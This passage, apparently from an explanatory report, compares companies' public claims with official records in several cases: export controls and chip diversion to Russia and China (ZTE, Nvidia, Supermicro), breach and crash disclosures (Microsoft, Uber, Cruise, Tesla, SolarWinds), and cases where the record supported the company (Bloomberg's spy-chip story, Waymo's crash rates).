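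The subcommittee also looked at how the companies answered trace requests. When investigators find a chip in a downed missile or drone, they can ask the manufacturer when the chip was made and who bought it. Most of these requests came from Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons recovered in war zones.

- Texas Instruments had received more than 100 requests since August 2022 and had apparently not given the organization any results by July 2024.
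- Analog Devices had received 20 and hadn't engaged with them by March 2024. It contacted the organization that July and asked it to send them again.
- Intel took between one and 14 months to reply, and more than two thirds of its replies took at least six. It answered one question about distributors by pointing to the list on its public website.
- AMD took three to four months, and its replies included manufacturing dates and, where available, the distributor and intended user.

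The companies' testimony in September 2024 sounded more reassuring. In *Statement of Shannon Thompson*, Thompson (2024) said that Texas Instruments engages directly with groups "such as Conflict Armament Research." The company had begun substantive work on the requests only after the subcommittee announced a February hearing with a witness from that group. In *Written Testimony of Jeff Rittener*, Rittener (2024) said that Intel had been "actively collaborating" on trace requests and that all its distributors underwent regular audits. According to the staff, none of the four companies audited every distributor's export controls each year. The companies' statements may all be literally true, because "engages" and "regular" are vague.

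The companies also disputed how much they could do. Thompson said Texas Instruments had stopped selling to Russia before it had to, and that any of its products shipped there were "illicit and unauthorized." The company sold more than 100 billion chips in 2021 and 2022, many of them simple parts that cost a few cents, and old stock can work for more than a decade. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Calls for Chipmakers to Boost Export Compliance, Scrutinize Distributors* (2024) reported that Analog Devices said it had refused sales to about 5,000 actual and potential customers. These are serious points, since export controls can't recall chips that are already in a warehouse in Shenzhen.

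Old stock is only part of the explanation. Scurry said that the AMD parts found on the battlefield were typically many years old. But Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research told the subcommittee that a growing share of the American chips in downed weapons had been made after the invasion, so exporters could not have stockpiled them before the war.

At the September hearing, Blumenthal accused the manufacturers of "objectively and consciously failing" to stop Russia from benefiting from their technology (Defense One, 2024). The records support the charge that they were slow, at least for the three that neglected trace requests. "Consciously" goes further than the evidence, because the staff did not show that a company knew a particular buyer was supplying Russia and sold to it anyway. The report is also the work of majority staff, not a judicial finding. Its figures are more reliable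 than its descriptions of the companies' conduct, since many of the figures come from the companies' own letters.

### ZTE's false report

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telephone networks, provides a much clearer contradiction. In March 2012, Reuters reported that ZTE had sold Iran's largest telecom company a surveillance system containing American technology, despite US sanctions. The evidence included a 907-page packing list that named products from several American companies. ZTE said it would curtail its business in Iran but later secretly resumed the shipments.

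While US authorities investigated, ZTE hid the renewed sales even from its own American lawyers, who unknowingly passed false information to the government. A team of employees removed records of the Iranian business from the data that outside forensic accountants were going to examine. In March 2017, ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement. It admitted sending about $32 million worth of American goods to Iran without a license. The criminal and civil penalties totaled $1.19 billion, of which the government suspended $300 million. The Commerce Department also suspended a seven-year ban on ZTE buying American technology, provided the company kept to the settlement.

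ZTE had promised to punish the people responsible. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, it told the department that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees and officials. It said four senior employees would leave and the other 35 would lose part of their bonuses or be reprimanded. After the department asked for a status report in February 2018, ZTE admitted in March that the four had left but that it had neither reprimanded the other 35 nor cut their bonuses.

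On April 15, 2018, the Commerce Department activated the ban. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and announced within a month that its main operations had stopped. ZTE objected that it had reported the problem itself, through its lawyers, and argued that it would have been irrational to mislead the government deliberately with so much at stake. The department was unconvinced because the false letters were part of a years-long pattern of deception. In June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior management, and accept compliance monitors chosen by the department. The department lifted the ban in July.

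ZTE's original crime concerned exports, but it was banned for a false report about a remedy it had promised. We can grade this claim as contradicted without relying on the department's view of ZTE's motives, because ZTE conceded the facts. Checking the claim would only have required comparing a list of 39 names with the payroll, but ZTE held the payroll, and the department didn't ask for a status report until more than a year after the first letter.

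### Nvidia and the diversion of AI chips

Nvidia designs the processors, called GPUs, that most large AI systems run on. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export the most powerful ones to China. Nvidia sells many of its GPUs to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, whose customers may resell the finished machines, so Nvidia often can't tell where the GPUs end up.

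In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said the company's newest systems weigh nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. Some evidence was already public. In February, Singapore had charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use certain servers, and a government minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips.

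There was more evidence that Huang could not have seen. Five days before the interview, federal agents had visited a New Jersey warehouse and watched people cover Nvidia GPUs with "SANDKYAN" labels, the name of an apparently fake company. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, describes the visit. According to Fox, the network bought GPUs through intermediaries who said the goods were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. The export filings called the GPUs "adapters" or "contactor controllers."

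The most serious weakness of customs records as evidence is that smugglers can falsify them. American exporters must file an accurate declaration for goods worth $2,500 or more, and knowingly filing a false one is a crime, but that may not deter someone who is already breaking the law. A search of the filings for GPUs would have missed the ones on these pallets, which agents found because they had received a tip.

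The Justice Department announced the Texas cases on December 8, 2025. They involve three men whose legal positions differed:

- Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. The court had scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.
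- Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company with a Chinese parent, was under arrest on a charge of conspiring to violate export law. Fox alleges that Yuan helped to arrange inspectors for the detained GPUs and to invent a story that would persuade the government to release them.
- Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, was under arrest on a charge of conspiring to smuggle GPUs.

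The charges against Yuan and Gong were allegations. Fox's statement was made under oath, unlike most civil complaints, but it needed to establish only probable cause. Hsu's guilty plea is much stronger evidence, and it covers the time of Huang's remark and the months before it. The department did not charge Nvidia.

Two days after the announcement, Nvidia responded to a separate news report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using smuggled chips. The report described people setting up data centers outside China to satisfy inspectors, then taking them apart and moving the equipment. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and that such smuggling seemed "farfetched," but that it would pursue any tip.

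In March 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment that describes a similar scheme (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*). They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, whom they call a fixer. The three allegedly routed servers containing Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers through a company in Southeast Asia. That company ordered the servers as if for its own use and became Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024. Prosecutors put the total server sales at about $2.5 billion.

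Supermicro checked the customer, but according to the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" employee to carry out an audit in 2024. Before a stricter audit in August 2025, Chang and Sun had the customer's warehouses filled with hundreds of "dummy" servers, which were nonworking replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun allegedly reported afterward that the audit had covered 2,107 units and gone smoothly, although the compliance employee responsible had spent it being entertained elsewhere at the customer's expense. In December 2025, the Commerce Department sent its own inspector, and Sun allegedly put out the dummies again. Surveillance cameras recorded someone using a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial numbers.

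Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, its chief executive Charles Liang or Sara Liu, the third co-founder. By March 23, 2026, Liaw and Sun were under arrest and Chang was a fugitive. Supermicro said it was cooperating and had dismissed Sun. It also said that Liaw had resigned from the board and that he and Chang were on leave. The account of the dummy servers is an allegation, including the parts that quote text messages and describe video. It is unrelated to a 2018 news report that spy chips had been implanted in Supermicro's motherboards.

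Supermicro has one older conviction for illegal exports. In 2006, it pleaded guilty to exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai six times between 2001 and 2003. It paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements. Prosecutors did not charge any of the three founders, so the case is weak evidence about whether Liaw is guilty now.

Nvidia's May 2025 statement is ambiguous. If Huang meant that nobody had any evidence of diversion, the Singapore case made that hard to defend at the time, and Hsu's plea later established that diversion was happening. If he meant that Nvidia itself had found none, the claim can't be confirmed or refuted, because no public record shows what the company knew. Its value would then depend on how hard Nvidia had looked and whether its checks could have caught a competent smuggler. If the indictment is accurate, auditors who visited the warehouses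 and counted boxes would also have reported no evidence of diversion.

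## How accurate were companies' first accounts of breaches and crashes?

After a breach or a crash, the company involved usually holds most of the evidence, such as server logs and camera footage, so customers, reporters and regulators have to start from its account. Investigators, prosecutors and courts have checked a handful of these accounts closely enough to show what the company got wrong, and sometimes when it knew.

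Suppose that thieves have broken into the fitness watch company's servers. Its notice to customers could fail in four ways:

- The company leaves out that the thieves also took passwords (omission).
- It sends the notice a year late (delay).
- It reports 40,000 stolen records when the thieves took 400,000 (understated scope).
- It blames a stolen laptop when the thieves came in through a badly protected server (false cause).

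Even an honest company can make several of these mistakes in the first days. The test of its honesty is what it knew when it spoke and how long it waited to correct its mistakes after discovering them.

### Microsoft and the stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board, a panel of officials and outside experts that reviewed major cyberattacks for the US government, linked the hackers to China.

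The hackers had a stolen signing key. When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a digital pass, called a token, and sign it with a secret key to prove it is genuine. Anyone with the key can forge tokens. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it work for government and business accounts too. State Department staff, not Microsoft, noticed the break-in on June 15, because the department had paid for extra logs and written its own alert to search them.

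Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on July 11 and added details three days later. Wiz, a cloud security company, soon concluded that the key could open many more types of application than Microsoft had indicated. The larger question was how the hackers had obtained it. Microsoft offered an answer on September 6, in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023):

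1. In April 2021, a system that used the key crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump.
2. Because of a software fault, the crash dump contained the key, which it should have left out.
3. The crash dump then went to a less protected network, where engineers look for the causes of crashes.
4. The hackers took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network.

Microsoft admitted it had no logs of the theft itself and called this route "the most probable mechanism." But it presented the first three steps as findings of its investigation. It also said the investigation was complete and the fault had been corrected.

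The Cyber Safety Review Board established that Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key and had only theorized that this was technically possible. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that it had realized soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, but it left the post unchanged. It told the board that the errors were "not material," and later that explaining its thinking about a correction would disclose privileged legal advice. After repeated questions from the board, Microsoft published a correction on March 12, 2024, 188 days after the original post.

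The board rightly disagreed that the errors were immaterial. A customer who read the September post would have concluded that Microsoft knew how the hackers had got the key and had fixed the problem. Microsoft did not know, so it couldn't be sure that they wouldn't do it again.

Microsoft also played down the original error when correcting it. It wrote that the September post "states that the actor access may have resulted from a crash dump," although that post had stated as fact that the key was in the dump. Microsoft also explained that the software fault had affected whether a dump could leave the secure network, not whether the key could be in it. One of the repairs Microsoft had announced in September therefore fixed a different problem from the one it had described.

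The crash-dump theory may still be right. Microsoft's leading hypothesis remained that the key had leaked through an operational error and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account. But Microsoft admitted that its investigation had not found the key in a crash dump, contrary to its September account. That account could have been an honest mistake by people who were too sure of a theory, but Microsoft's months of silence after it knew the claim was wrong could not have been.

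The board couldn't fine Microsoft or force it to produce documents, so it relied on the company's cooperation. The board said Microsoft cooperated fully, and it got the correction by asking repeatedly. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

### Uber's year of silence

Microsoft at least told the public about the break-in within a month of learning of it, whereas Uber took a year to disclose its own. In 2016, two hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

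The FTC was already investigating Uber's data security after an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the agency ten days before he learned of the second breach in November 2016. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its "bug bounty" program, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws, and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. It told neither its customers nor the FTC. In August 2017, Uber agreed to settle the FTC's case over the earlier breach while the agency still didn't know about the second. Uber disclosed the second breach in November 2017, after a new chief executive took over.

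A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing justice and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025), Sullivan argued on appeal that the jury should have had to find a link between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding, and that prosecutors should have had to prove he had a duty to disclose what he withheld.

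The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments in March 2025. It also ruled that treating the hack as a bug bounty and having the hackers sign agreements did not make it legal after the fact, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025). Sullivan's lawyer said he would ask a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. Legal experts doubted the court would agree, the Daily Journal reported in *9th Circuit upholds conviction of former Uber security chief* (2025).

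The verdict concerns one executive, but Uber itself admitted in a 2022 agreement with prosecutors that its staff had failed to report the breach to the FTC. Uber had also paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the states.

Early uncertainty does not excuse Uber. Although a company may need weeks to count stolen records, Uber knew enough within about a month to pay the thieves and make them promise to keep quiet.

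### Cruise's missing 20 feet

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors (GM), reported its crash promptly but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

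Cruise told reporters that the other car had hit the woman and that its own car had braked hard. Within hours, Cruise staff learned from the full video taken by its car that it had dragged her, but the company did not add this to its statement.

Companies must report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. Cruise had several chances to tell NHTSA about the dragging, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*:

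- On the morning after the crash, employees summarized it for the agency by videoconference and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show the video, but because of technical trouble the part with the dragging didn't play.
- That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report, which had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. It left out the dragging. The same day, employees gave NHTSA a copy of the video that included it.
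- Ten days after the crash, Cruise filed another report and did not correct the omission.

Cruise's best defense is that it handed over the video, which a company determined to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do. But NHTSA asks for a written account so that its staff don't have to discover the most serious fact about a crash by watching the video.

The public learned of the dragging on October 24, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise soon took all its driverless cars off the road. In the summer of 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service in driverless cars, fined Cruise $112,500. In September, NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November, Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.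 The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December.

Cruise admitted to providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. It agreed to the criminal fine in a deferred prosecution agreement, which means prosecutors filed the charge but will drop it if Cruise meets certain conditions for three years. Cruise has to run a safety compliance program and report on it every year.

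That admission went further than the findings of a law firm Cruise had hired to investigate. In January 2024, Cruise published the firm's report, which also disclosed that the Justice Department was investigating (Liedtke, 2024). The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the videoconference with NHTSA. They blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators.

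### The crash data Tesla said it lacked

Cruise gave its regulator the decisive video of a crash within a day, while Tesla said for more than a year in a lawsuit over another crash that it did not have the key data.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

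Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot" of data, which engineers can use to reconstruct what the car's systems detected. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who opened a copy of its contents that October. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that within minutes he found the data and a confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla then conceded that the data had been on its servers all along.

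The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data, and they had some evidence. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its central database. A Tesla technician had also sworn that, while helping the police in 2019, he never switched on the unit holding the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that statement because other evidence contradicted it. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had no reason to hide data that helped its case. He argued that the data proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs used the same data to show that the car had detected a pedestrian 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds.

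Judge Beth Bloom mostly sided with Tesla on intent. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), she was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, but she called its failure to find the data negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. The plaintiffs had asked her to punish Tesla by deciding the case, or its central issue, in their favor, which requires a very high standard of proof. Their failure to meet that standard doesn't prove that Tesla acted in good faith.

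A judge in another Florida lawsuit was much harsher. Tesla's lawyers had written in June 2025 that the company "did not locate any" of the incident reports that Tesla's testing rules required. The judge called this "not credible" and said that it "appears to have been a willful and/or intentional misrepresentation," Electrek reported. Carelessness could easily explain one failure to find important records, but it is a weaker explanation for two failures in similar cases.

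In August 2025, the jury in the Key Largo case found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The verdict doesn't establish that Tesla hid anything, because the jurors were deciding who was responsible for the crash, but the argument over the data may well have influenced them.

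Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber asked the court in July to throw out the verdict, as did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who proposed capping the punitive damages if the court upholds Tesla's liability, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

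Tesla has also had trouble reporting crashes on time. Under the same NHTSA order that applied to Cruise, carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes, although most had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of them. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The audit is meant to establish why the reports were late, whether they were complete and whether Tesla has failed to report other crashes. Opening an audit doesn't establish wrongdoing, and Tesla's explanation is plausible. But NHTSA uses these reports to spot dangerous defects, so even innocent delays can mean that defects are found later.

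### Four victims of the SolarWinds hack

Investors also rely on companies' accounts of breaches. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing computer networks. Thousands of organizations installed the updates, and the hackers then chose some of them to examine more closely. The SEC later charged four technology companies over what they told investors about the hackers' intrusions into their systems.

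The SEC announced the settlements on October 22, 2024, in a statement that the privacy blogger Dissent (2024) reposted in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains that the SEC accused two of the companies of describing a real event as only a possibility, and the other two of disclosing an intrusion but leaving out important details.

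| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC alleged it knew | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Break-ins were a hypothetical risk | It had suffered two intrusions linked to SolarWinds and lost gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Hackers had seen a "limited number" of its emails | They had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | General warnings, almost unchanged from earlier years | Hackers had been in its network | $995,000 |
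| Mimecast | Hackers had taken some code and login credentials | What kind of code they had taken, and how many encrypted credentials they had accessed | $990,000 |

Unisys and Check Point used wording similar to Facebook's warnings to investors that developers "may" misuse data. Avaya's statement understated the scope of its breach. The SEC said Avaya never publicly corrected the statement, according to the law firm Miller Nash.

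Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They called the cases "a hindsight review to second-guess the disclosure" and said that the SEC had relied on "immaterial, undisclosed details," according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Their objection is somewhat persuasive for Avaya and Mimecast. Every summary of a break-in leaves something out, and three years later it is easier to say which details mattered to investors. If companies expect a fine for each missing detail, they may disclose so many trivial ones that investors miss what matters. The objection is weaker for Unisys and Check Point because, if the SEC was right about what they knew, they could see at the time that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

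All four companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's account, so no trial decided which side was right. The charges were also relatively mild. Davis Polk's *SEC charges public companies with inadequate disclosures* notes that the SEC alleged negligence, not intentional fraud, and charged no individuals. The SEC dropped its more ambitious case against SolarWinds itself in November 2025.

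### Which of these errors could be honest?

| Case | Kind of failure | Time until someone corrected it | Could early uncertainty explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's account of the stolen key | False cause, then delay | 6 months | Yes at first, but not once Microsoft knew of the error |
| Uber's breach | Delay, and omission toward the FTC | 1 year | No |
| Cruise's crash reports | Omission | 3 weeks until the public knew | Only for the first few hours |
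| Tesla's crash data | Omission | About 17 months after the first request | Possibly; the judge found negligence |
| Tesla's late crash reports | Delay | Several months or more | Possibly |
| Unisys and Check Point | Omission (alleged) | More than 3 years, until the SEC's orders | Not if they knew what the SEC alleged |
| Avaya and Mimecast | Understated scope (alleged) | More than 3 years, until the SEC's orders | Partly; it depends which details mattered |

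Of the four errors, naming a false cause is the easiest to make in good faith, because investigators begin with theories and the logs needed to test them may no longer exist. Microsoft had developed 46 hypotheses about the stolen key, and it could have avoided the mistake by presenting the crash dump as one of them.

Honest companies also tend to understate the scope of a breach at first, because investigators keep finding more. Microsoft initially told the Commerce Department that the hackers had accessed the department's data on June 21, 2023. Logs that Microsoft later supplied showed access by June 6. An early number is best read as a minimum, even from a company with a good record.

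Omissions are harder to excuse when the company already knew the missing fact. Cruise's employees knew about the dragging, since they had tried to show NHTSA the video that morning. Tesla's case is less clear because the people answering a question at a large company may be unable to find data the company owns, though the result is the same for anyone relying on the answer.

Almost all the errors in these cases made the company look better than the facts did. This is suspicious, because honest mistakes should sometimes make a company look worse. But regulators have little reason to investigate a company that exaggerates its own breach, so such mistakes would rarely appear in their files.

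## When has the official record supported the company?

Some checks clear the company or greatly weaken the accusation. Three well-documented examples involve a news report of spy chips in servers, a fraud case over a software company's security statement, and a driverless-taxi company's claims about its crash rate.

### The spy chips that nobody has produced

On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on the main circuit boards of Supermicro servers. Factories in China had supposedly added the chips, and the servers were meant for Apple and other companies as well as US military and intelligence agencies (Meyer, 2018, *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*). Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources and said the attack had reached about 30 American companies (*Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion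 of China's hardware*, 2018).

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro immediately denied Bloomberg's spy chip story, and their denials were unusually specific. Apple said it had "never found malicious chips" in any server, Vanian (2018) reported. Amazon denied working with the FBI to investigate malicious hardware, and Supermicro said no government agency had ever contacted it about the matter, according to AIwire (2018). A leaked email or an FBI agent willing to talk could have refuted these statements, and a listed company that lies about such things risks a fraud case. Apple guessed that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in a lab (Data Center Knowledge's *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg’s Spy Chip Report*).

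Bloomberg answered that six current and former senior national security officials contradicted the denials. But within two days, the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies (CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*). This is weaker support than it sounds, because an agency may have no reason to doubt a statement it has never investigated. Bloomberg's sources had described an FBI counterintelligence investigation, which Homeland Security may not have known about (Bloomberg's *U.S. Agency Backs Tech Firms Denying China Hacked Their Systems*).

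Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called for a retraction two weeks after Bloomberg's report (Fleishman's *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*, 2018). Amazon and Supermicro soon did the same, but Bloomberg stood by its story. In December, Supermicro announced that an outside audit of old and new boards had found no malicious chips (iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?*, 2018). The security expert Bruce Schneier considered such an attack plausible but didn't believe the report. He argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that somebody would have published a photo of a chip by then, and that spies have easier ways to get into a network.

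*The Long Hack*, Bloomberg's February 2021 follow-up, described a decade of US investigations into Supermicro products. It alleged tampering with the servers' startup software as well as added chips. This time some sources gave their names. Supermicro denied the new story too, and Bloomberg again did not produce a chip.

No court or agency has made a finding on any of this, so the strict grade for the companies' denials is "undecided." That grade makes the accusation look stronger than it is. Technicians open servers every day, and if 30 companies had owned bugged ones, a chip would probably have reached an independent lab by now. The story about Apple and Amazon is therefore probably wrong. It remains unsettled whether the FBI investigated some lesser kind of tampering. The 2026 indictment of a Supermicro co-founder doesn't resolve that question, because it concerns where servers went rather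 than what was on their boards.

### The fraud case against SolarWinds

A "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website described the company's access controls, password requirements and software testing. After Russian hackers inserted malicious code into its Orion program, the SEC investigated whether the statement was true. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

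The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) cites internal documents, including a presentation in which Brown wrote that the state of security "leaves us in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets." It calls the company's security problems "pervasive, systemic, and material." The SEC objected to the Security Statement, press releases, blog posts, podcasts, the company's warnings to investors, and its first report on the attack in December 2020. It also accused SolarWinds of breaking the rules on internal controls.

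In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. Tannenbaum and Rudawski (2025), in *SolarWinds Dismissed*, summarize the reasons:

- The press releases, blog posts and podcasts were "corporate puffery," meaning praise too vague for an investor to rely on.
- SolarWinds was still investigating when it first reported the attack, and the SEC was judging that report with hindsight.
- The law on accounting controls is about financial transactions and doesn't cover cybersecurity.
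- Two misclassified security incidents did not show that the company's system for disclosing problems was generally deficient.

At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the company would then have broken the law. Engelmayer therefore didn't decide that the blog posts were accurate, and his calling them "puffery" is no evidence that they were. He let one claim proceed, that the Security Statement misdescribed the company's access controls and passwords, because the passages about them were specific enough to be false.

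The evidence on that claim was better for SolarWinds than the SEC had alleged. In a 2025 joint statement of undisputed facts, the SEC acknowledged that the company had carried out practices described in the Security Statement, including giving employees access according to their roles, enforcing password complexity and testing software for vulnerabilities. SolarWinds argued that the SEC now "all but concedes the point" (MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025)). That June, the SEC still opposed the company's request for judgment, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025).

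On July 2, less than three weeks before a hearing on that request, the two sides announced a settlement in principle (Bloomberg Government's *SEC Reaches Settlement With SolarWinds Over Sunburst Breach* (2025)). It never took effect. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the case for good, and SolarWinds paid nothing. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion" and takes no position on the facts. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the SEC didn't explain what had changed since July.

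Tannenbaum and Rudawski see the dismissal as part of a shift in enforcement under the new administration. Politics may therefore partly explain it, which makes it weak evidence that SolarWinds told the truth. The SEC's earlier acknowledgment is much better evidence, because lawyers who are still fighting a case have little reason to concede facts they could dispute. It confirms that the practices existed, though not that SolarWinds followed them consistently. Brown's warnings don't contradict this, since a company can enforce a password policy and still be very vulnerable. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* quotes the chief executive's conclusion that the team had "acted with integrity throughout," but the record doesn't establish that much.

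### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, provides the strongest confirmation of the three. It claims that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do in the same places. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 and publishes these rates:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
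|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The crash data come from reports that operators of driverless cars must file with NHTSA. Waymo publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the count.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It sorts Waymo's crashes into 11 types and compares them with police-reported crashes in the same areas. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, because streets differ in risk. The study found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So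 Good*.

Critics object that Waymo's own staff wrote much of this research. Peer reviewers can judge a method, but they don't normally search for crashes that a company left out. The result also depends on choices the staff made, such as raising the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. That adjustment is reasonable, but without it the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent.

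An outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 one by one and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, because operators at the time had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles of driving without a human, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, who would have had about 200 over the same distance.

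IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had an injury crash rate 81 percent lower than that of human drivers, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Waymo because it included every reportable Waymo crash but only the reported human crashes, and drivers fail to report about half of theirs.

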